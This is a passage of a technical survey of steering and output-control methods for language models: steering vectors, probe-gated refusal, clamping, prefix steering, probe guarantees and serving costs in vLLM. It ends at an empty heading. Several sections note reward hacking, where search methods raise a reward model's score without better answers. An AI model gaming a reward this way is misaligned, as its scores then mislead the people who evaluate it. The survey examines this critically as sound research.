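One of their results is hard to explain as a word bias. On CLUTRR, steering raised the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B from 0% to 100%. The researchers say that the model had not been producing readable answers, and that the vector forced out labels that happened to be correct. But each of the two labels is correct for half of the CLUTRR questions, so a bias towards one label would have scored 50%. The steered model used both labels and got every question right. Either the vector let the model output answers it had already computed, or something in the test revealed the answers.

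The audit provides little evidence about earlier layers because it tested only one vector there, at layer 2. That vector raised accuracy from 63.4% to 78.9% but turned 3,465 correct answers into wrong ones.

### Trained vectors at the last layer and before it

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, froze all of a model's weights and used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train one steering vector at a single layer, then repeated this for every layer. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, on six mathematics tests. All results use a sampling temperature of 1.

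| What the researchers trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3% |
| A vector at the last layer | 29.4% |
| A vector at the next-to-last layer | 36.9% |
| A vector at the best single layer (the 17th) | 40.1% |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9% |
| All the model's weights | 43.8% |

Some of these gains may come from more concentrated probabilities rather than better reasoning, because the unmodified model scored 24.8% when it always chose the most likely token.

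The last-layer vector worked mainly by changing the first word of the answer. Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix gave the highest score to "To", and in use the vector also raised probability most for "To" at the start of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt raised the unmodified model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. A word bias can evidently have a large effect if it changes an early word on which the rest of the answer depends.

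On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector favoured "Step" but helped much less. With greedy decoding, putting "Step" in the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbs later words, because its effect cannot be limited to the first position.

To compare the layers, they averaged the change each vector made to the final hidden state over many tokens. They compared the directions of these averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. On the Qwen model, the averages for any two layers before the last had a similarity of at least 0.75, while the last layer's average had a similarity of only about 0.21 to the others.

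Vectors trained at most layers therefore lead to a similar average word bias, different from the one that training finds at the last layer. Even so, the earlier vectors are unlikely to be mostly word biases. A last-layer vector can add any fixed change to the final hidden state, including the average change that an earlier vector produces. If this average were responsible for the benefit, training at the last layer should have found it and done about as well. The last-layer vector reached 29.4% accuracy, while vectors at 25 of the 27 earlier layers reached between 35.1% and 40.1%.

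The part of the change that varies with context therefore seems to matter, although training may have missed a better last-layer vector. Adding an earlier-layer vector's average change directly at the last layer would settle the question.

Experiments on the next-to-last layer support the same conclusion. When the researchers added that layer's trained vector after the last layer, with no further processing, accuracy dropped to about the level of the last-layer vector. When the vector skipped the last layer's attention but still passed through its feed-forward part, it kept more than half of its gain on Qwen and about 70% on Llama, so one feed-forward step was enough to make it more useful than a fixed word bias. On Qwen, it made "To" more likely at the start, but it also replaced "solution" with "calculations" in the middle of a sentence and favoured line breaks and code comments.

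These vectors were trained on a reward, whereas the vector in the Cambridge audit was a difference of means. The two studies are compatible, because a late-layer vector built from examples that differ in one word can be little more than a bias towards that word, while a vector trained at an earlier layer can do more.

### Searching for a good bias at every position

Two methods deliberately use the last hidden state. They search for a separate vector for each position in the answer to a single prompt, which by the algebra above means choosing a different word bias at each step. Searching over hidden states is easier because a vector has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens.

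*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) uses random noise to search for answers with high reward. In each round, the program generates 32 answers by adding noise to the last hidden state at every position and picking the token with the highest resulting score. A reward model scores the answers. The program then averages the 32 sets of noise, giving far more weight to those that led to high rewards, and draws the next round of noise around this average. The weights also include a term that discourages large departures from the base model. After 32 rounds, the program returns the best of all 1,024 answers.

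With the same number of answers, the method achieved a higher average reward than best-of-N in 11 of 12 combinations of prompts, base model and reward model. Its advantage was smaller when GPT-4 compared the answers, so some of the extra reward evidently did not reflect better answers. It won more often than best-of-N in nine combinations, tied in two and lost in one. In the most favourable cases it won a little over half the time and lost about 40% of the time, but on the HH-RLHF prompts most differences were a few points, with 100 prompts per comparison.

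In the early rounds, the noise changed the top-scoring token at only about 10% of positions. This proportion grew as the search went on, and so did the chance of generating text that the base model would rarely write.

Entesari and colleagues try to limit such departures with MISVO, a method that starts with zero vectors and generates 16 or 32 answers per round. After each round, it adjusts the vectors to make the tokens of above-average answers more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. It also returns the best answer from any round.

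The obvious penalty is the length of the vector, but vectors of equal length can have very different effects on the output. MISVO instead uses half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

penalty = ½ · Var(Wu), with each token v weighted by p(v)

In the running example, the changes are 0 for "expert", +1 for "adult", −1 for "idiot" and +1 for "apple". Their weighted average is 0.028 and their variance is 0.439, so the penalty is 0.220. The vector (1, 0) has the same length, but it raises "expert" and "adult" together and its penalty is only 0.090. A vector that raised every logit equally would have a penalty of zero, as it should, because it would not change any probability.

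The formula approximates the KL divergence for small changes. Here the penalty is 0.220, close to the true divergence of 0.200. For a vector three times as long, the penalty is 1.98 and the true divergence is 1.01, so the approximation is poor for strong steering. Entesari and colleagues prove that the gradient of the penalty matches that of the divergence over a whole answer when the vectors are small, but they don't prove this for large vectors.

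The reported average reward was highest for MISVO in six of seven combinations of model and task, including one tie with best-of-N. On 500 prompts from a human-preference dataset, MISVO beat best-of-N on all four models, for example by 9.29 to 8.70 on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Importance sampling beat MISVO on Llama-3-8B. On 120 programming problems, MISVO passed 73.9% of the tests with the smallest model, and best-of-N passed 70.3%. An operator would need such tests at the time of use, because the method searches for programs that pass them.

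In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, the researchers measured how much the final vectors changed the smallest model's predictions. They summed the KL divergence over the positions in the base model's answers.

| Method | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| Same search without a penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Same search with a penalty on length | 8.39 | 0.9 |
| Importance sampling | 9.28 | 303.9 |
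| Best of 256 answers | 8.89 | not measured |

The penalty reduced the divergence by about 70% and did not lower the reward. But MISVO is "minimally invasive" only compared with other steering of this kind. By the best-of-N formula, choosing the best of 256 answers gives a divergence of at most 4.55, about a tenth of MISVO's. The comparison is rough because the two figures refer to different texts and MISVO also selects its best answer at the end.

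The rewards need similar caution. On the preference prompts, the same reward model guided the search and scored the result, so MISVO may have exploited the reward model's errors. For the same number of answers, MISVO needed about three times as much memory as best-of-N and took about twice as long, so best-of-N could have drawn roughly twice as many answers in the same time.

### How to test a steering vector

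For a vector added after the final rescaling, the algebra already gives the answer. For any other vector, an operator can combine the checks that Yuan and Vlachos recommend with the averaging that Sinii and colleagues used:

1. Run the same texts through the model with and without the vector, and record the change in every token's logit at each position. Subtract the average change over the vocabulary, which has no effect on the probabilities, then average over all positions. The result is the fixed bias closest to the vector's effect.
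2. Answer a new set of questions three times: without any change, with the vector, and with the fixed bias. Don't use a gate.
3. Include questions that the model already answers correctly at least 95% of the time. They should have the same possible answers as the failed questions, but a different correct one. Count how often the model gives each answer.
4. If the model reasons before it answers, apply the vector only to the reasoning, and then only to the answer.

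If the fixed bias reproduces both the gains and the new errors, the vector is a word bias for practical purposes, and the operator can use the simpler method. If the vector helps where the bias does not, doesn't harm answers to the familiar questions, and still works when applied only to the reasoning, it probably changes more than the choice of words.

Meeting all of these conditions at the same strength matters more than their order. Yuan and Vlachos would classify a vector as a genuine repair if accuracy on the familiar questions stays at 95% or more, but a vector with no effect would also meet that standard.

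Behaviours such as politeness have no fixed set of answers to count, so a judge can score the texts from step 2 instead. An extra check, based on the experiment with "To", takes little work. The operator finds the word that the vector raises most at the start of an answer, makes the unsteered model begin with that word, and measures how much of the steering effect this reproduces.

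## Keeping hidden-state steering within limits

A standard steering vector shifts every hidden state by the same amount, even when the state already shows the desired behaviour or the answer needs no change. Researchers have tried to reduce the damage this can cause by limiting when the vector acts, how far it moves a state and how many tokens it changes. Some methods also come with proofs about the hidden states, but these don't cover the generated text.

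### Steering only when a probe fires

Conditional activation steering (CAST) applies a steering vector only to certain inputs. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) presents it as a remedy for vectors that make a model refuse every request, including harmless ones. A condition vector represents the inputs that call for steering, such as harmful requests, and a behaviour vector represents the response, such as refusal. CAST measures how well the hidden state matches the condition vector and adds the behaviour vector only if the result is on the chosen side of a threshold. Otherwise, the model behaves exactly like the base model.

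The gate's errors matter most when the inputs that need steering are rare. Suppose 20 requests in 1,000 are harmful, and the gate opens for 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. It then steers 19 harmful requests and 49 harmless ones, so 72% of the requests it steers are harmless. According to the paper, results are highly sensitive to the threshold and other settings, and a poor refusal vector can fail even when the gate opens correctly. An operator could choose the threshold using held-out harmless requests, as Einbinder and colleagues do to limit false interventions by their filter.

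*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several later versions. SafeSwitch uses a trained probe as the gate, and AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength using one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. AlphaSteer calculates the added vector from the hidden state under a null-space constraint, so harmless requests should produce a vector close to zero. How well the constraint works depends on the sample of harmless requests used to construct it.

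### Setting a value instead of adding an amount

Clamping sets a hidden state's component along the steering direction to a chosen value, however large a change that requires. Let d be the steering direction, scaled to length 1, and let s(h) = d · h be the component of the hidden state h along d before clamping.

Addition: h becomes h + k · d

Clamping: h becomes h + (k − s(h)) · d

If three tokens start with amounts of 1, 3 and 5, adding 2 gives 3, 5 and 7. Clamping to 3 raises the first, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third.

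The clearest test of clamping comes from speech generation. In *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026) studied three systems that read text aloud by generating sound tokens one at a time. They took the steering direction from recordings they had artificially slowed down and sped up. The table shows the results of a strong slow-down at the same k for both rules. A runaway output is one that reaches the length limit without ending, and word errors are counted from an automatic transcript.

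| System | Word errors, unsteered | Runaways, addition | Word errors, addition | Runaways, clamping | Word errors, clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 6.6% | 92% | 86.1% | 0% | 8.6% |
| MOSS-TTS | 13.5% | 25% | 40.6% | 0% | 9.1% |
| CosyVoice2 | 7.3% | 0% | 55.3% | 0% | 16.2% |

Added steering keeps slowing the speech even after it is slow enough, and each steered token becomes part of the recording that the system continues. In a test of speeding speech up, added steering made a long sentence faster and faster, whereas clamped speech settled at a steady rate within a few words.

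The comparison exaggerates the advantage of clamping because the same k steers more strongly under addition. On MOSS-TTS, addition slowed speech by 21% at a k of −0.66, while clamping slowed it by 28% at −1.47. When both rules were instead set to make speech 25% slower or faster, neither caused runaways on Qwen3-TTS or MOSS-TTS. On CosyVoice2, the word error rate for faster speech was 17.6% with clamping and 4.1% with addition, although addition fell slightly short of the requested speed.

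The result may not carry over to text, for three reasons. First, politeness can't stay at one level throughout a sentence the way speaking rate can. Heyman and Vandeputte found that an instruction affects some tokens far more than others, so clamping every token to the same level would force politeness into numbers and commas. Second, time-stretching changes the tempo of a recording while preserving pitch and voice, but nobody has an equally clean way to change only the tone of a paragraph. Third, the speech systems imitate a voice and treat their own steered output as part of the voice to imitate, which may make them drift faster than a text model would.

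Another safeguard is to preserve the norm, or length, of the hidden state by rescaling it after the addition. Without rescaling, steering can stretch the state to several times its length, and later layers then have less influence on it because their outputs stay roughly the usual size. But rescaling also shrinks everything else in the state. For example, adding (6, 0) to (3, 4), which has length 5, gives (9, 4). Rescaling that to length 5 gives (4.6, 2.0), so the second number is roughly halved even though the steering vector added nothing to it. In the speech tests, addition broke down and clamping did not, and rescaling did not change that overall result.

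An operator can also steer at a point where a change does less damage. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) edits attention's query vectors. However much a query changes, the attention head still outputs a weighted average of existing value vectors. In the paper's tests, steering the residual stream changed later hidden states 10 to 100 times as much as steering the queries, and it shifted next-token probabilities much more for comparable control.

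### Steering only some of the tokens

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) apply an ordinary difference-of-means vector to the last token of the prompt, and sometimes to the next few tokens, then let the model write without further steering. This method, prefix steering, can still affect later text because the steered token's keys and values remain in the cache and because the first words of an answer influence the rest. In one example, the model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse a request for drug synthesis steps. The experiments do not show which of the two mechanisms matters more.

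In October 2026, Zhu and Zhu reported testing different steering durations on OLMo 3 7B, an openly available model. They measured control as the share of safe responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and capability as accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions. For each duration, they chose the steering strength that gave the most control on a small tuning set while preserving at least 80% of the model's usual accuracy.

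Steering for a short duration kept most of the control achieved by steering at every token and preserved more of the model's accuracy. Longer interventions made the model slightly safer but reduced its capability more. Stronger steering partly made up for a short duration, but when applied at every token, it reduced accuracy substantially and improved safety only a little.

A simple calculation explains how strength can replace duration. Because attention averages the value vectors, adding a vector with strength λ to several tokens shifts a head's output in proportion to λ times their total attention. Steering a single token produces the same shift with a strength of

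β = λ × (attention to all steered tokens) / (attention to the single token)

If 128 tokens steered at strength 0.1 receive 60% of the attention and the last prompt token receives 4%, β is 0.1 × 60 / 4 = 1.5. This formula assumes that steering doesn't change the attention weights, which is only approximately true. Of the strengths tested on HarmBench, β most closely matched the attention output under full steering, on average. Zhu and Zhu still chose the strength by its effect on behaviour, because matching full steering may also reproduce the damage that full steering causes.

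The pattern was similar across five tasks and four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. It also appeared with COAST, which preserves a hidden state's norm, so preserving the norm evidently doesn't remove the drawback of steering every token. COAST also sets the state's angle to the steering direction. Among the states that meet both conditions, it picks the one that disturbs other features least. It weights these disturbances by statistics from ordinary hidden states, whereas the variance penalty of Entesari and colleagues weights changes to the logits.

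Two of the tasks required math solutions to end with the answer in a fixed form, either in a box or in plain text. Prefix steering influenced this last line long after the intervention ended. Prompting worked well for boxed answers, sentiment and politeness, while steering gave stronger control of safety and plain-text answers. In Cai and colleagues' tests, by contrast, steering never produced a required closing sentence. The results may differ because math solutions already tend naturally to end with "The answer is" and a result.

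The comparison may be unfair to full steering because the strengths tested were spaced a factor of ten apart, so a better setting could lie between them. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. MMLU-Pro would reveal that problem, but it would not reveal whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. Zhu and Zhu say their experiments do not show that a steered model is safe to deploy.

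In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) choose which tokens to steer at random, rather than choosing the first ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity from steering all of them. Steering towards fear or sadness needed more tokens, and steering 70% of tokens gave over 75% of the full effect. On Gemma-2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose with the share of tokens steered.

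These results don't show that steering only some tokens is better than steering all of them weakly. The main comparison kept the strength fixed, so steering fewer tokens also meant less steering in total. By Taimeskhanov and colleagues' rule for weak steering, halving the strength everywhere would cut the added prediction error to about a quarter, while steering half the tokens would only halve it. The rule fails at high strengths, so a fair test would keep the total amount of steering equal.

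Eshraghi and colleagues also steered the first 32 or 64 tokens of the prompt and found this less effective than steering randomly chosen tokens. This does not contradict the case for prefix steering, because a single random draw decided whether to steer the whole block. At a steering probability of 50%, half the answers therefore received no steering.

### Adjusting the strength during generation

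Feedback methods measure the current state and set the strength accordingly. Zhu and Zhu tested two such rules on text. The first, adaptive activation steering (ACT), uses a probe that scores how strongly the hidden state already shows the target behaviour:

strength = 12 × (1 − probe score)

A state with a score of 0.2 receives a strength of 9.6, and one with a score of 0.9 receives 1.2. The other rule, dynamic activation composition, calculates the next-token probabilities with and without strong steering. It uses the KL divergence between the two distributions as the strength, up to a maximum of 2, so steering weakens once it would hardly change the next token. On OLMo 3 7B, these rules sometimes gave more control than a short prefix, but they did not consistently improve both control and accuracy.

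Stronger evidence for feedback comes from robotics. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered a model that moves a robot arm. To make the arm move higher, they measured the error e, the gap between its target and actual height, at every step and set

strength = a · e + b · (sum of all errors so far) + c · (change in e since the last step)

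The controller's first term responds to the current gap, the second strengthens the correction if the gap persists, and the third reduces overshoot. With this controller, the arm completed about 71% of its tasks, close to the rate without steering, while strong fixed steering reduced success to as little as 1.8%. A robot's height is easy to measure from outside the model, but measuring politeness in text would require a probe or a judge, and the controller would also respond to that instrument's errors.

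### A guarantee about a probe

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, offer a proof instead of test results alone. Their method, linear semantic control, allows a range of values and edits a hidden state only when it falls outside. At each steered layer, a linear probe computes w · h and converts it into the probability that the text has some attribute, such as toxicity. Keeping this probability at or below p means keeping w · h at or below c, where c = ln(p/(1 − p)). If the state exceeds the limit, the program adds the shortest vector that brings it back:

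edit = (c − w · h) / |w|² × w

Here |w|² is the squared length of w. Any part of the edit perpendicular to w would lengthen the edit without changing the probe's reading, so the shortest edit is parallel to w.

Suppose w = (1, 2) and h = (1, 1). The reading is 3, or a probability of 95%. For a limit of 50%, c is 0 and the edit is (−0.6, −1.2). The new state, (0.4, −0.2), has a reading of 0. Each layer's edit is the smallest possible, but the method steers every layer after the eighth and does not minimize the total change.

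The guarantee is exact for the probe and holds for any prompt. In tests on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Mistral-7B, the probe's readings after each edit fell within the requested range.

The text can still be toxic after an edit stops the probe from detecting toxicity. Suppose toxic passages raise two numbers in the hidden state together, and the probe has learned to read only the first. The edit lowers that number, but later layers can still use the other one to produce an insult. The speech study by Verdini and colleagues found a related problem. Probes could read speaking rate at almost every layer, but steering changed it only when applied around the middle of the network.

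Cheng and Amo Alonso show that the guarantee would extend to the text if the probe were correct for every hidden state the model could reach, but they acknowledge that this is rarely true. Their probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity and 80% for sentiment. Stricter limits steadily reduced the number of toxic and negative texts, but even the strictest did not eliminate them.

Switching from English to Spanish worked better, at least on text like the probe's training data. The table shows a separate classifier's average probability that the output was Spanish. The edits kept the probe's probability of English at or below 0.5%.

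| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2b | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 98.7% | 91.3% | 98.8% |
| Poems | 98.7% | 81.6% | 98.9% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 98.6% | 60.7% | 98.6% |
| Program code | 88.9% | 28.7% | 93.1% |

Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese instead of Spanish. Its probe had learned only to distinguish English from Spanish, so a state that led to French could probably satisfy the limit. The method's guarantee held in every row of the table, including the one where Gemma mostly failed to write Spanish. A format mask avoids this problem because its parser checks the text itself.

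Cheng and Amo Alonso refer readers to a later study by Michaelov and colleagues (2026) for a fuller treatment of language steering with this method. They also observed that the method works less well when the undesired attribute is already in the prompt.

### Following a value function through the hidden states

A linear probe always edits along the same line, but a nonlinear value function can point in a different direction for each hidden state. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, train such a function on hidden states to predict the final reward. For each token, the program starts with an edit u of zero and repeatedly updates it:

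u becomes u + α × (gradient of V at h + u)

V is the value function, α is the step size, and the gradient points in the direction in which V rises fastest. The edits change both the output that determines the next token and the stored states that later tokens use.

Controlled decoding uses a similar forecast to adjust the logits instead. Kong and colleagues report that representation editing outperformed existing test-time methods, among which they count guided decoding.

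A later study supports only part of this claim. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, reran the method with its official code but did not compare it with controlled decoding. They also trained a variant, Pref-CTRL, whose value function learns to score preferred answers above rejected ones. The table shows how often three judge models chose each method's answer over the one people had preferred. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, and the base model was Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B.

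| Method | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 85.3% | 78.9% | 72.1% |
| Conditional steering | 86.0% | 79.9% | 74.7% |
| Representation editing | 85.5% | 84.0% | 73.1% |
| Pref-CTRL | 85.7% | 84.3% | 73.6% |
| Fine-tuning on preferences | 86.8% | 78.7% | 75.8% |

The steering methods differed widely only with the DeepSeek judge. Results from the other two judges slightly favored conditional steering. With the Llama judge, Pref-CTRL led representation editing by 0.2 points, or two answers in 1,000. The paper marks this difference as statistically significant, but it is too small to matter. On SHP, a set of Reddit questions, Pref-CTRL's gains with Vicuna-7B ranged from 0.2 to 6.7 points, depending on the judge. The main results leave out the unmodified model, so they do not show how much any of these methods improved it.

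Representation editing does not guarantee a better answer, because the edits are chosen to raise a predicted reward, which may differ from the actual reward. In tests of Pref-CTRL, the average reward peaked at a step size of 0.5 and 100 steps per token, and larger values of either lowered it.

A higher reward may not mean better answers. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna-7B, representation editing earned a higher average reward than fine-tuning (−5.41 against −5.59), but the fine-tuned model did better with all three judges. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the fine-tuned model's answers beat the human-preferred ones 81.2% of the time, compared with 73.3% for representation editing. This may be reward hacking, because the value function had learned from the same reward model that calculated the average.

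## What each method needs from the system that serves the model

An operator can use a control method only if the serving system gives access to whatever the method changes. Many operators send requests to a model on another company's servers through a commercial API, and they can't use most of the methods above. The serving software also determines how much extra computation a method needs and whether it works with the techniques that make generation fast.

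### What an operator can reach

| Method | Access it needs | Where an operator can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Finished answers | Any API, plus a separate scorer |
| Fixed logit bias | A setting that accepts token numbers | Some API models, or the operator's own server |
| Format mask | A setting that accepts a schema or grammar | Many API models, or the operator's own server |
| Score table, expert pair | The logits at every step | The operator's own server |
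| Value filter with a probe | Hidden states to read, and control of sampling | The operator's own server, with extra code |
| Activation steering | Hidden states to change | The operator's own server, with extra code |

OpenAI lets users apply a fixed bias by sending a list of token IDs, each with a value from −100 to 100. A value of −100 usually blocks the token, and 100 forces the model to choose it.

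Many newer models do not accept logit bias. In mid-2025, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, listed it among the parameters that reasoning models do not support, along with temperature, nucleus sampling and token log-probabilities. OpenAI's API reference still included logit bias in March 2026. A later version, with gpt-6.2-astra as the example model, refers readers to a separate guide for the parameters that reasoning models do not support, so OpenAI customers have to check each model.

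The withdrawal does not seem to have been uniform, though the evidence is from users' reports rather than company statements. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user applies a bias to gpt-5-chat-latest and notes that it works only at certain sampling settings. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user posts the error message that GPT-5 models return when asked for log-probabilities.

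Format control remained available and expanded. In August 2025, Microsoft listed a tool for constraining answers with Lark, a grammar library, on the same page where it said reasoning models don't support logit bias. A provider can apply a mask on its own servers without showing the customer any logits.

Operators who run a model with downloadable weights have more freedom. vLLM, an open-source serving program, accepts custom logits processors, code that receives the logits at each step and returns changed ones. The example in vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* masks every token except one that the user specifies.

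vLLM needs a plug-in to change hidden states. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents one from IBM that both reads and changes them, because vLLM alone supported neither. vLLM may now support some reading, since its documentation lists a feature called "Hidden State Extraction". Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, a plug-in from a UK government repository, also reads and changes hidden states.

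### The cost of one token

A model such as Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 16 billion. For a model of this size, the table gives approximate totals for each token of the returned answer, with N = 8 answers or K = 8 candidate tokens.

| Method | Operations per token | Relative to no control |
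|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at one layer | 16 billion + 8,192 | 1.0 |
| Fixed bias or score table | 16 billion + at most about 130,000 | 1.0 |
| Expert pair, 1 billion parameters each | 20 billion | 1.25 |
| Value filter, 5% of first draws rejected | 22 billion | 1.4 |
| Expert pair, 8 billion parameters each | 48 billion | 3 |
| Value head on all 8 candidates at every step | 129 billion | 8 |
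| Best-of-8, without scoring | 128 billion | 8 |
| Best-of-8, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model | 256 billion | 16 |

The value head in this example has about 34 million parameters, the size Einbinder and colleagues used, so running it takes only 67 million operations. Producing the hidden state it takes as input requires far more computation, because the model must first process each candidate token. Their filter draws one token and draws the others only if the first fails. The model has to process an accepted token anyway before it can write the next one, so a successful first draw adds almost no computation.

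These totals overstate the delay on a lightly used server, where reading the weights from memory takes most of the time. This model's weights take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the server can use each read for all eight answers if it generates them in parallel. On a busy server, the eight answers take up capacity that other requests could have used.

Best-of-N also needs more memory. This model stores about 131 kilobytes of keys and values per token, so eight answers of 500 tokens take 524 megabytes, compared with 66 for one. The user sees nothing until all the answers are finished and scored, whereas token-by-token methods can show the text as the model generates it. Drafting with a smaller model, as Geuter and colleagues do, reduces the computation, but the user still has to wait for each step to be selected.

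In measured tests, steering slows generation more than its arithmetic suggests. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports speeds for its vLLM-based tool on a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives them in tokens per second.

| Steering | Many requests, answers up to 2,048 tokens | One request, answers up to 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,563 | 67.8 |
| One layer | 7,244 | 60.6 |
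| All 28 layers | 7,074 | 53.3 |
| Three vectors at all 28 layers | 6,854 | 44.4 |

With many requests, steering one layer reduced speed by 4.2% and steering all 28 reduced it by 6.5%. If the additions caused most of the slowdown, steering 28 layers would have slowed the system far more than steering one, so most of it probably comes from interrupting the serving program's optimized routine. Xu and colleagues call the slowdown minimal, which is harder to justify for a single short answer, where three vectors cut speed by about a third. They used vectors of zeros to keep the answers the same length, so the test measures only speed.

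The choice of software had a larger effect. With every layer steered, EasySteer generated 7,074 tokens per second, while two older tools, pyreft and repeng, generated 653 and 317. Ko and colleagues reduce the interruption by building the steering step into vLLM's CUDA graphs, recorded sequences of operations that a graphics processor can replay without waiting for instructions. They describe the remaining overhead as small but give no figures.

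The value filter's speed depends more on its strictness than on the number of candidates, K. On HH-RLHF with K = 40, the filter by Einbinder and colleagues generated 68.9 tokens per second when it could change 5% of safe answers, and 44.7 when it could change 85%. At the 5% setting, raising K from 10 to 80 reduced speed only from 70.0 to 66.7. K had no clear effect on safety or helpfulness in these tests, so an operator can probably save time by using 10 candidates.

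### Sharing a server with other requests

A server usually processes many requests together in a batch. A logits processor in vLLM receives a table with one row of logits per request and changes only the rows that need it. Each request can have its own settings, such as a different bias, but vLLM loads the processors only at startup, so an operator must restart the server to install a new kind of control.

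For steering, the plug-in has to work out which hidden states belong to which request, because vLLM joins the tokens of different requests into one sequence for the forward pass. *vLLM-lens* reads the boundaries between requests and applies each vector only within its own request, even when the model runs across several GPUs. Adding the vector to the whole batch would also steer other customers' answers.

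Steering also complicates prompt caching. Servers often save the keys and values computed for a common prompt and reuse them for later requests. Requests with and without logit changes can share these keys and values, but steered and unsteered requests cannot if the vector acts on the prompt. A server that matches saved prompts by text alone could reuse steered keys and values for an unsteered request, or the reverse. The operator has to cache steered and unsteered prompts separately, or start steering only after the shared part.

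Some large services also use separate machines for processing prompts and writing answers. Logit changes only need to run on the machines that write answers, and NVIDIA's Dynamo system runs them only there, according to *Logits Processing*. Zhu and Zhu's prefix steering changes the last token of the prompt, so it would have to run on the prompt machines as well.

### Drafted tokens

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by using a small model to draft several tokens, which the main model checks in one pass. The main model accepts or replaces each token according to a rule that leaves the main model's probabilities unchanged. In vLLM, each request then has one row of logits per drafted token instead of a single row.

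Each row then needs its own mask. Suppose the small model drafts `4` and `}` after `{"seats":`. The mask for the first row must allow digits, and the mask for the second, which follows the drafted `4`, must allow only `}`.

Not every processor can do this. The example code in vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* includes DRY, a penalty on repetition that subtracts this amount from the logit of a token that would extend a repeated passage:

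penalty = multiplier × base^(repeat length − allowed length)

With a multiplier of 0.8, a base of 1.75 and an allowed length of 2, the penalty lowers the logit of a token that would extend a five-token repeat by 4.3, which divides its odds by about 73. The penalty depends on the exact text so far, which changes with each drafted token, and the example stops with an error if speculative decoding is on. vLLM's *Model Runner V2* describes a redesigned core that makes speculative decoding easier to combine with sampling settings, but each custom processor still has to handle the additional rows.

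Control can also reduce the benefit of drafting. To get the chance that the main model accepts a drafted token, take the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each token in the vocabulary and add them up. In the running example, suppose the draft model has the same probabilities as the base model, so the main model accepts every draft. If the operator lowers the logit of "idiot" by 3 in the main model only, acceptance falls to 81%. The text still follows the controlled probabilities, but it takes longer to generate.

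Applying the same bias to the draft model restores full acceptance in this example. Steering is harder to match in the draft model, which usually has hidden states of a different size and so needs its own vector. If the draft model isn't steered, the main model rejects more drafts as steering moves it further from its usual behaviour.

### What has to be rebuilt

| Method | New model, same tokeniser | New tokeniser | New policy |
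|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bias | Retest | Look up every token number again | Edit the list |
| Format mask | Retest | Rebuild the token tables | Edit the grammar |
| Expert pair | Retest and adjust the strength | Replace the extra models | Retrain them |
| Value head | Collect new answers, retrain and recalibrate | The same | Relabel, retrain and recalibrate |
| Steering vector | Recompute it, then choose a layer and strength | The same | Write new examples and recompute it |
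| Best-of-N | Retest N | Nothing in most cases | Change the scorer |

An API bias identifies tokens by number, so it can fail when the tokeniser changes. The forum user mentioned earlier blocked token 168394 to stop gpt-5-chat-latest from opening a code block. GPT-2's smaller vocabulary has no token with that number, and in another large vocabulary it could stand for an ordinary word. DRY avoids the problem by storing strings and searching the current tokeniser for every token that contains them.

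Settings for hidden states are tied even more closely to one model. A sample configuration from Ko and colleagues lists 41 attention heads in IBM's Granite 3.1 8B by layer and head number. Another model may have heads with the same numbers, but they won't necessarily have the same function.

A value head takes the most work to replace. Einbinder and colleagues needed 120,000 labelled answers for HH-RLHF alone. An operator could relabel the same answers when the policy changes, but a new model requires new answers as well as new labels, because its hidden states and its chance of a safe ending will be different. A reward model that takes only text as input avoids the problem of changed hidden states.

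The serving software also changes. The July 2026 copy of vLLM's *Logits Processors* requires developers to write a function that tracks how requests move within a batch. By November, vLLM had replaced this design and rejected processors that did not follow the new one. Between the first two versions of their plug-in, Ko and colleagues rebuilt how it attaches to vLLM. An operator who depends on either kind of add-on should pin the software version and repeat the control tests before each upgrade.

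### Records that an auditor can check

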